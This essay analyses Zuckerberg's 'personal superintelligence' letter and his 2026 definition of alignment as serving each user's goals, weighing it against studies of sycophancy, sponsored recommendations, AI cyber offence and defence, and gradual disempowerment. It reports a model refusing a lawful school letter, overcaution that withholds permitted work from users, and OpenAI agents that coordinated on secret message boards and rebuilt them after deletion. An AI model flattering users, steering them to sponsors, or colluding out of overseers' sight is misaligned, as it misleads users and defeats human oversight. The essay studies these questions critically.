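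Zuckerberg gives several answers at once to the question of what counts as serving a user. "Achieve your goals" refers to what the user asks for, "what they value" to the user's values, and "the person you aspire to be" to something like the user's better judgement. Suppose a man wants to write a novel but spends every evening watching short videos. An AI that goes by his aspiration would interrupt him, while one that learns his goals from his behaviour, which is what Meta knows most about, would find him another video. Either AI could fit Zuckerberg's description of personal superintelligence.

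Zuckerberg gives no rule for conflicts between users, such as when two want the same flat or one wants to harass another. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, pointed out that deepfake pornography and harassment were already popular uses of AI, and guessed that Zuckerberg's honest answer about preventing them would be "TBD". The nearest thing to a ranking in the letter is the word "Still", which makes empowerment the norm and caution the exception, but Zuckerberg doesn't say when the exception applies. Meta keeps its written risk rules in a separate document, which he doesn't refer to.

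An analyst on the call asked what outsiders should watch to see whether the superintelligence effort was on track. Zuckerberg listed the quality of his team and its models, the rate at which Meta's other AI systems were improving, and how much the new models contributed to that improvement. Products, billions of users and eventually revenue would follow. Meta could do well on every item without helping any user get closer to a goal, and none of the items would measure harm to other people.

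The letter does little to bind anyone, since it mostly states beliefs that Zuckerberg can change. Pixel Envy's *The Vagueness and Vagaries of ‘Personal Superintelligence’* revisits his 2019 "privacy-focused vision", in which he wanted end-to-end encrypted messaging across the company's products, controls to delete or hide old posts automatically, and apps that worked with other companies' apps. By mid-2025 Meta had turned encryption on by default in Messenger but not in Instagram, neither Facebook nor Instagram had automatic deletion, and only Threads was at all open to outside services. This mixed record suggests that Zuckerberg's letters are better read as signs of where Meta will spend money than as specifications.

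### From open models to careful ones

For most of the Llama years, Meta released its models' weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone could download and modify them. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that it "will be safer than the alternatives". In the letter a year later, he gave safety as a reason to hold models back. Advisor Perspectives (2025) called this a "critical pivot" and took the letter as a strong hint that Meta would keep its personal superintelligence closed.

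Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's thinking hadn't "particularly changed", since it had always released some models and kept others. His earlier remarks give this some support. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, recalled that Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to release. But on the investor call he also gave a reason that he had left out of the letter. He said the biggest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run, so Meta had to wrestle with whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". In 2024 he had argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models. Now that he has both a safety reason and a commercial one for keeping a model closed, nobody outside Meta can tell which was behind a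 given decision.

The pivot was partial. Over the following year Meta released both open and closed models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

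Whether Meta releases a model's weights affects whose goals the model can serve. A user who has the weights can retrain the model, and Meta can't later change that copy, but a stalker can also use the weights to train away any refusals Meta put in. If Meta keeps the weights, it can enforce limits on the stalker, but it can also favour its own interests over the user's. In the same paragraph, Zuckerberg promises to put power in people's hands and to be careful about releases, without acknowledging that more of one can mean less of the other.

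### Users will automate the work themselves

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in posts that Futurism quoted. He argued that it doesn't matter whether Meta directs superintelligence towards mass automation, though Zuckerberg seemed to think it did. If everyone gets a superintelligence, including business owners, Adler wrote, "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Stopping them would take "incredibly restrictive usage policies", and customers would move to providers without such policies.

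If the owner of a firm with ten bookkeepers asks her AI to do the books, it will, because its job is to help her achieve her goals. The bookkeepers can use their own superintelligences to apply for jobs at other firms, but those owners may have automated their bookkeeping too. All of this can happen without central direction. In Zuckerberg's farming example, too, people could leave the land only because machines and better methods took over much of the work. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* makes the related point that the promised abundance can only come from automating work. Meta was already testing AI agents that handle messages from a business's customers, and customer service was Altman's example of a kind of job that AI would eliminate.

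If the AI really does surpass people in every way, Adler is right about automation. His point about competition is a forecast, and a law binding every provider would weaken it. He doesn't refute the other half of Zuckerberg's contrast, the word "centrally". It could matter a great deal whether the gains go to millions of business owners or to three AI companies. But the bookkeepers own neither kind of business, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain what they would live on. If a tax on the owners supported them, they would still be living on a dole.

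### A pitch for glasses and advertising

Other critics found little substance in the letter. Karpf wrote that it said "almost nothing at all". Pixel Envy found the wording vague enough to cover whatever Meta did next, whether a virtual assistant or animated stickers in chats. In Om.co's *Decoding Zuck’s Superintelligence Memo* (2025), the veteran technology writer Om Malik estimated that about 25% of the text was genuine strategy and called the rest aspirational marketing and positioning. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, thought the vision was small compared with the spending and asked whether Meta shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. Transformer doubted that Zuckerberg believed in superintelligence at all, but also reported that Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, finds Zuckerberg "more interesting/thoughtful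 internally".

The complaint about vagueness bears on the alignment target, and the example of the novelist and his videos shows why it is fair. The complaint about ambition has nothing to do with whom the AI serves, because an AI that cures cancer could be working for anybody.

So does the complaint that this is a sales pitch. Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion revenue that quarter, about 98%. On the call, Zuckerberg listed five business opportunities in AI, with better advertising first and "more engaging experiences" second. He credited improved recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. In 2019 LeCun had told Russell that Facebook no longer used time spent as a criterion. Reporting time spent to investors doesn't mean Meta trains its systems to increase it, but product teams will notice which numbers the chief executive reports.

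Every user's AI is run by a company with goals of its own. Meta earns money when the novelist watches another video, and the letter doesn't cover what his AI should do in that case. This doesn't make Zuckerberg insincere, and a company can profit by serving its users well.

### What can be said for it

The best defence of the letter is that a short text can set a direction and leave the specification for later. In Juggins's terms, Zuckerberg had published an idea rather than a target, but every target starts as an idea. The direction is also a real choice, because a developer could instead build AI that serves a government, or AI that looks after people according to the developer's notion of their good, as Hinton's AI mothers might. If users decide what AI should help them do, no company has to settle questions on which people disagree, and people whose aims are unpopular but harmless still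 get help. Zuckerberg's claim that progress has come from people pursuing their individual aspirations is debatable, but it is a serious reason for the choice, and most of the critics did not address it.

This excuses the lack of technical detail, but not the lack of any limit on what a user may ask for, because a limit can be short. LeCun's whole target fits in one sentence: the machine does what people ask, subject to guardrails. Zuckerberg could have written "so long as it harms nobody else" to tell readers that the other family's interests matter too, and worked out the hard cases afterwards.

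## August 2026: Alignment defined as serving each user's goals

Zuckerberg's letter set no limit on what a user may ask for. A year later, in the essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that an aligned agent is one that shares "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He set a limit in half a sentence, allowing for "important legal and safety boundaries", before returning to the many goals and views that people hold. Near the end, he promised that Meta would put great effort into alignment in the sense of "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours".

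This is Meta's first explicit alignment target. Zuckerberg reaches it in four steps:

1. People hold different values, so they would make different trade-offs on important questions.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. The history of democracy and economics shows that there is no one objective answer to what the best life is, so people should decide for themselves.
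4. Each person should therefore have an agent that shares that person's goals, and no laboratory should use alignment to enforce a central set of values.

### Disagreement and shared limits

The first step is plainly true, and the second follows if benevolence means giving people what they most want. But people can agree on which outcome is worst even when they disagree about which is best.

Suppose two parents disagree about how a school should admit pupils. One prefers an entrance test to a lottery and the other prefers the lottery, but both rank last a test whose marks the school secretly alters for its friends. No policy gives both parents their first choice, yet both would want an AI to refuse to alter the marks. *Aligned with Whom?* proposed this kind of partial ranking as a workable form of social alignment. Conflicting values are therefore a good reason to object to a company that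 tries to rank everything, but not to a short list of things no agent may do. Zuckerberg presumably accepts this, since he allows for boundaries, but he doesn't say what they are.

Personal agents don't remove the conflict in the second step either. Even if both parents have perfectly loyal agents, the school will still have one admissions policy. Zuckerberg expects people with competing agents to check one another, which is a claim more about power than values.

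In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Petter Bae Brandtzaeg (2026), who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, objects that some goals don't belong to individuals. He agrees that a single central superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that people also need schools, hospitals and democratic procedures, and that problems such as pandemics and climate change require collective judgement. A personal agent could help with some of this, for example by explaining a planning proposal or finding neighbours who also oppose it, but it would do so only if its user asked. An agent that helps its user avoid a shared burden would fit Zuckerberg's definition of alignment just as well.

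### The school letter

Zuckerberg gives one example of the alignment he opposes. He writes that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents "because it thought standardized testing was unethical". He doesn't name the model or its developer, so outsiders can't check what happened or whether the developer intended it.

As he describes it, the refusal was a mistake. The letter was lawful, schools are entitled to a view on testing, and parents who disagree can apply elsewhere. Other models have refused reasonable requests too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, quotes Claude Opus 4 warning that materials criticising governments could put people at risk if someone used them in protests. That may well be true in some countries, but protesters usually want to weigh that risk for themselves.

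Now suppose that 70% of the school's pupils passed their exams and the head asks the agent to write 95%. Her goal is still to attract families. An agent that simply shared her goals would write the false figure, and one that refused would be holding her to a standard of honesty she has just rejected. Zuckerberg could answer that false advertising is illegal, so suppose instead that the letter is accurate but mentions only the one subject in which the pupils did well. The agent could write it without comment, write it and tell her what is missing, or refuse. His definition doesn't specify which it should do. I would pick the second, which leaves the decision with the head and would also have been a better response to the original letter.

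### Who draws the boundaries?

Legal limits on what an agent may do vary by country and still permit a good deal of cruelty. In some countries it is a crime to insult the president, so an agent that obeyed local law everywhere would refuse to help a dissident. If Meta had the agent help anyway, Meta would be acting on its own values.

Roy Austin, a former vice president of civil rights at Meta, raised the second problem three days after the essay appeared, in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026). He asked what happens "if people value bullying, harassment and misinformation", or want a strategy for oppressing a whole community. He pointed out that Meta's Community Standards, the rules for its social networks, still limit bullying, harassment and misinformation, even after the company weakened its rules on hate speech. Much of what those rules cover is legal in the United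 States. Meta must either let its agents write posts that its own apps would take down, or count some of its own standards among the "safety boundaries". The second option seems much more sensible, but it would mean that agents do enforce company values, so "not our company's" is an overstatement.

Zuckerberg wants some values built in. In the part of his essay about competition between countries, he writes that the leading AI systems must "encode our values", meaning those of the United States and other democracies. A user who rejects democracy would still get an agent built on democratic values. Many people would welcome that, but the choice would be made centrally on the user's behalf.

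Meta has written boundaries for its chatbots before. In August 2025, two weeks after the letter on personal superintelligence, Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. A chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

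Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. Later that month it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. US Senator Markey (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg on 8 September that Meta should stop minors from using its chatbots altogether, as he had urged in 2023.

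The rules are older than the definition, and a company can write bad rules under any target. But in both examples, Meta's staff had to decide whether the chatbot should go along with a user, and they decided it should. That choice reflected the company's values as much as a choice to refuse would have. Austin calls the second example an accommodation of "sycophancy", an AI's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.

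### When a user's goal harms someone else

Academic work on assistants gives Zuckerberg some support. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues compared AI assistants with doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, whom we expect to act in our interests. They argued that many AI assistants have built-in conflicts of interest and quietly benefit their makers at the user's expense. A loyal assistant would minimize such conflicts, disclose the rest and put the user first. This goes further than "not ours" because it includes a duty to disclose.

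But a human professional's loyalty to a client has limits. A lawyer may not present evidence she knows to be false, even to help her client, and a court or professional body can punish her if she does. In one of Zuckerberg's thought experiments, everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. If these lawyers followed the same rules as human lawyers, they would sometimes refuse their clients' instructions for the sake of the other side.

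*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, describes alignment as a relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can be misaligned by favouring the developer over the user, or the user over everyone else. Zuckerberg's definition directly addresses the first failure and relies on the boundaries to prevent the second.

In the flat example, only the boundaries could stop the woman's agent from lying about the other family, because a lie could help her achieve her goal just as a higher offer could. The family may have no agent to represent it. Austin notes that a third of the world's people have no internet access.

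Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see a user's information. This would protect somebody who asks about an illness or a violent husband. But if the landlord complained about a lie, nobody at Meta could look up what the agent had done, so the family's protection would depend almost entirely on how Meta had trained the model. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but he doesn't explain how Meta would do this for someone in private mode.

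### When users disagree with their later selves

Zuckerberg's agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback while he trains. If he wants to work until three in the morning, the agent has to choose between that goal and the one he set last month. This case is easy because both goals are his and he can tell the agent which comes first.

Serving a user's longer-term interest is harder when he has never stated it. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may want his agent to agree that she was unreasonable, but in a year he may wish it had suggested an apology. An agent that gives him only what he asks for may help end his relationship with her, while one that decides for itself what he will later want begins to resemble Hinton's AI mother. The agent's answers may also change what he wants, a central problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. If the agent tells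 him every evening that he was right, he may never want to apologise, and it will seem to have served him perfectly.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues weighed such trade-offs in a 2024 article on personalising the alignment of language models to individuals. Personalisation can serve people whose preferences are lost in an average, but it can also make users dependent and isolate them from other opinions. They proposed layers of control in which governments set the outer limits, companies that offer a product can add their own, and users adjust the model within both. Zuckerberg's sentence describes a roughly similar arrangement, but Kirk and colleagues specify who is responsible for each layer.

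### The argument from adoption

Zuckerberg has a further argument that would make many of these questions less urgent. He argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests, so billions of people will adopt personal agents only if the agents are aligned with them. He concludes that once billions are "using and scrutinizing" such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He later says this holds "by definition".

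The argument works for failures that users can see. An agent that books the wrong flight or refuses to write a school letter will lose customers, and its maker will hear about it. This pressure is real, and a laboratory that uses its models only internally doesn't face it.

For failures that users can't see, the argument also depends on people noticing when an agent serves them badly. Meta's history is a reason to doubt that they do. Enormous numbers of people used Facebook while it maximised click-throughs, an objective the company later dropped. Users may also stay with an agent they distrust because it holds years of their messages and plans, or because the alternatives are worse. Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, doubts that users can scrutinise an agent at all, since its motives are hidden from them.

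Even if users noticed everything that affected them, adoption figures would reflect only their judgments, not the effects on other people, such as the landlord who believed the lie.

### Do people notice flattery?

Flattery is a good test of the missing premise because a flattering answer can please people without serving them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

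Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants got replies that endorsed their conduct in a quarrel, and others got replies that criticised it. Compared with the criticised group, the flattered group changed as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
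| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Their own past quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted the flattering models more, and were about 13% more inclined to use them again. They often described these models as "objective" or "fair". The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from participants disliking the criticism.

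*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

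In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The difference was small, and users of the flattering AI spent no less time with other people. The conversations were also about topics where uncritical support could do harm, so the effect of everyday use may be even smaller. But a user who becomes slightly less satisfied with her friends is unlikely to blame a chatbot that makes her feel understood.

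Accuracy doesn't necessarily please users either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested how often each version answered correctly when a user pushed back. A version told to put accuracy first answered 81.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. In separate studies, 200 people discussed policy with one of the versions and 198 got feedback from one on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, including the one told to agree with the user. The finished emails, though, were about equally good whichever version had helped.

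### Evidence that users can cope

The best evidence on Zuckerberg's side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or giving some of it away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought their choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and in tasks with a right answer it made people somewhat more accurate.

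Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect flattery from a chatbot and discount what it says, but still learn something from it. When they tested an even more flattering version, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Companies therefore don't seem to gain by making their models ever more flattering.

This weakens the more pessimistic reading of the other experiments, but it doesn't make the argument from adoption sound. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, competition keeps flattery at the level users enjoy, which may not be the level that serves them best. Their tasks also had little in common with family quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found the harm.

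Whether people notice the flattery seems to depend on whether they are asked to look for it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), who were asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy, told the flattering ones from the rest very easily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a chatbot to find faults in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic one reinforced their misconceptions and worsened their results, yet most of them said they hadn't noticed the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people. They concluded that people show a "preference for and blindness to" such AI, as PsyPost reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

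Someone using a personal agent to get through the day is much more like the novice than the rater. "Using and scrutinizing" are separate activities, and evidence that billions of people would use an agent is not evidence that they would scrutinize it.

### Who pays for the agent?

The argument from adoption needs the most support where the user's interests differ from Meta's, usually over advertising. The essay never uses the word "advertising", according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.36 billion, up 27% from a year earlier. Zuckerberg promises free versions of the agent for billions of people but doesn't say how Meta will pay for them.

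Meta already uses AI conversations to sell advertising. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and adverts people see. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and then sees adverts for hiking boots. Meta presented the change as a way to make its apps more relevant, and pointed users to its existing advert controls. It said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects for this purpose. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used Meta AI could not opt out. Axios reported in August 2026 that Meta could also train its systems on nearly every interaction with Meta AI, though the company had recently added an incognito mode.

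An advert for boots may suit a hiker well, but the conflict between users' and advertisers' goals becomes serious when the agent itself does the shopping. PPC Land asks whose goals prevail when a consumer's agent deals with an advertising system that works for Meta and its advertisers. Austin answers that the public should not trust an assistant that companies can pay to steer its recommendations.

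In an experiment with 23 leading language models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator gently nudged them towards it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, found that users can resist this with a short instruction of their own. The most effective instruction cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. This helps people who know to use such an instruction, but a traveller who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to.

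The private mode Zuckerberg promises would deal with part of this, because Meta can't target adverts using conversations it can't read. But Meta could still train an agent to favour sponsors.

PPC Land says the commitment to help people achieve "their goals, not ours" can't be checked, because Zuckerberg attached no measure to it. A measure does exist, at least for shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the products in a shop as sponsored, let people choose with or without a chatbot's help, and asked them which products they thought had been promoted. If an agent is neutral, people should pick sponsored products about 20% of the time. Meta could run this test on its own agent and publish how often users bought sponsored products and how often they realised the agent had promoted them.

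## August 2026: The claim that many agents will keep each other in check

In the second thesis of his 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg expects other people's agents to stop any agent that behaves badly, so he doesn't need every agent to behave well. He writes that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", as they do in a democracy, so the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone. He calls this a balance of power and applies it to crime, jobs, government tyranny, rivalry between countries and the control of AI itself.

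If he is right, the gaps in his definition of alignment matter much less. The woman's agent might lie to the landlord about the rival family, but the landlord's agent would check the story and the family's agent would deny it.

### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation.

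The example works well because a trial already has two opponents who can answer each other and a judge who makes both follow the rules. A second lawyer does much less good where there is no judge, or where the injured party never learns of the dispute. The lawyers also have to be roughly equal. Zuckerberg plans to offer agents for free and auction extra computing power, so a property company could have its lawyer work on a case for a week while the tenant's free one gets a few minutes. That may still be an improvement for a tenant who has no lawyer now.

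In the second thought experiment, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, these superintelligences would find and repair the flaws in every system. This assumes that discovering a flaw helps the defender at least as much as the attacker, and that the defender installs the repair in time. In the third, a single company with superintelligence would crush its competitors, while a market in which everyone had it would be more dynamic than today's. This assumes that intelligence is the scarce resource, and that a rival's customers, data and capital won't decide who wins.

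Zuckerberg's case depends on a head start for defenders as well as on wide distribution. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that the defenders who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources than those actors. He says they will have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems early. This is compatible with his wish to favour individuals over institutions if the state has more power than any one criminal but not more than the public as a whole.

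### Has AI helped attackers or defenders?

Cybersecurity offers the most evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains why theory alone can't settle the question. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, which would leave 39% open to attackers. But most attacks take several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. If an attack has five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching each, the attacker goes unnoticed only 33% of the time.

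*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a contest in which AI agents defended identical systems while attacking their opponents. Attackers had no significant advantage when a successful defence meant patching a flaw without breaking the service. The contest resembles Zuckerberg's thought experiment because both sides had the same tools and the same kind of system to protect.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release it to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited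 within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an initial 1.4%.

Part of that fall may only reflect the larger number of disclosed flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,800 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5%. Mosk did find that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. So publishing many more flaws didn't help attackers, which had been a reasonable fear, but it is less clear that it hurt them. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the repairs.

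The defenders in this study had a better model than their attackers could get. The result therefore supports giving defenders early access, which Zuckerberg wants, but the study didn't test what happens when everyone gets a model at once. The head start he has in mind would be short, because he also argues that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

Giving attackers and defenders the same model wouldn't make them equally able to use it. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why in September, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's often gets none. The defender's program also acts on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore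 has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it.

For most of 2026 the expected wave of attacks didn't come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

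This complicates Zuckerberg's argument that open models make systems safer, though he points out that Hugging Face used them for repairs after its break-in. The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so many victims could have protected themselves with ordinary precautions. But some organisations can't manage even those. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) highlights under-resourced bodies with old systems, which face stronger attackers but can't make use of AI defences. A small hospital, for example, may have the same model as the criminals but nobody who can install a patch without stopping the scanners.

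Zuckerberg answers that, in the long term, superintelligence will make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That may well happen for new software. For now, large firms with skilled staff and a head start seem to be doing well, and organisations without either have more to fear than they did a year ago.

### One attacker and many defenders

In biology an attack can spread faster than people can apply the defence. Even if a defender's AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test, manufacture and inject it, and the virus keeps spreading while they do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

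Wide access also increases the number of attackers. If a billion people have a model that can help design a pathogen, and one in 100 million is willing and able to use it that way, there are ten attackers. The other users' access to the same model doesn't cancel out that threat. A better lawyer for a tenant directly offsets a better one for the landlord in court, but a personal agent can't offset an infection its user caught on a train.

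Zuckerberg approaches biological risk with "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster, and he would change the strategy if harmful examples appeared. Physical controls are sensible, but they centrally restrict what people may obtain, so for biology he relies partly on the kind of remedy that the balance of power was supposed to make less necessary.

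Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor.) Open models strengthen the objection, because a change of strategy after the first such harm wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded.

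### Many agents with one blind spot

A billion agents don't provide a billion independent checks if they all run the same model. Suppose a forged bank statement fools a typical agent 20% of the time, and ten agents examine it. If their errors are independent, all ten miss the forgery about once in ten million cases. If all ten run one model, and the forgery exploits a flaw in that model, all ten miss it 20% of the time, as often as a single agent would.

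Zuckerberg writes that the balance would be better if several frontier laboratories had models with different values. That would help, but Meta plans to deliver its own agent to billions of people, and in the example of the flat, the woman, the family and the landlord might all be using it. Their agents would at least have different goals. The family's agent would have a reason to check carefully any claim that the family owes rent, while the woman's agent would not. But different goals don't help the agents catch a flaw that their shared model can't detect, and an agent that Meta trains and runs is unlikely to be a good check on Meta.

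Agents may also cooperate when people expect them to compete. Newton's column reports that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in coordinated through secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents worked for one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents that serve rival users, but it does show that many agents won't necessarily oppose one another.

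### When every agent does its job

People could lose control even if no agent ever colluded or made a mistake. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers who will follow orders. The argument then runs as follows:

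1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
2. Competition pushes everyone to use it. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't.
3. People lose the leverage that came with being needed. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.
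4. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. Companies that no longer need staff, for example, can spend their profits on lobbying against rules that would protect jobs.

None of these steps requires an agent to disobey its user. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen while each system does exactly what its instructions specify. For example, each client is better off with a superintelligent lawyer, but once everybody has one, laws and contracts can become so complicated that only AI can follow them. People would then have to take their lawyer's word for what they had agreed to.

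Kulveit and colleagues also argue that markets, states and culture can't be counted on to correct one another, because influence between these systems can just as easily do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, people become dependent on the state just when it no longer depends on their taxes. In their argument, competition takes control away from people, which is a serious difficulty for Zuckerberg because he relies on competition to keep people in control.

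Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out people's ability to fight back. He objects that all its feedback loops make matters worse, and that it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, much as customers rush to withdraw their money when they think a bank will fail. He argues that the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the trend well before the technology is complete.

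He is surely right that people won't all sit still. But strikes and protests work largely because someone needs the participants' cooperation, so the resistance he expects would have to succeed while that cooperation is still needed. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can intervene now. They suggest an AI delegate that argues faithfully for a person's interests and can keep pace with other AI, which is close to Zuckerberg's personal agent. They list it alongside mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic processes, and don't expect it to be enough on its own.

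### A self-improving system with 2% of the computers

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his thesis. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Such a system might find ways to get at least 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a small fraction of the world's computers.

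A system with 2% of the world's computing power has 2 units to everyone else's 98. After the 100-fold gain, its 2 units do the work of 200, which is about two-thirds of the new total. With the same gain, a system that started with a little under 1% of the world's computing power would pass everyone else combined.

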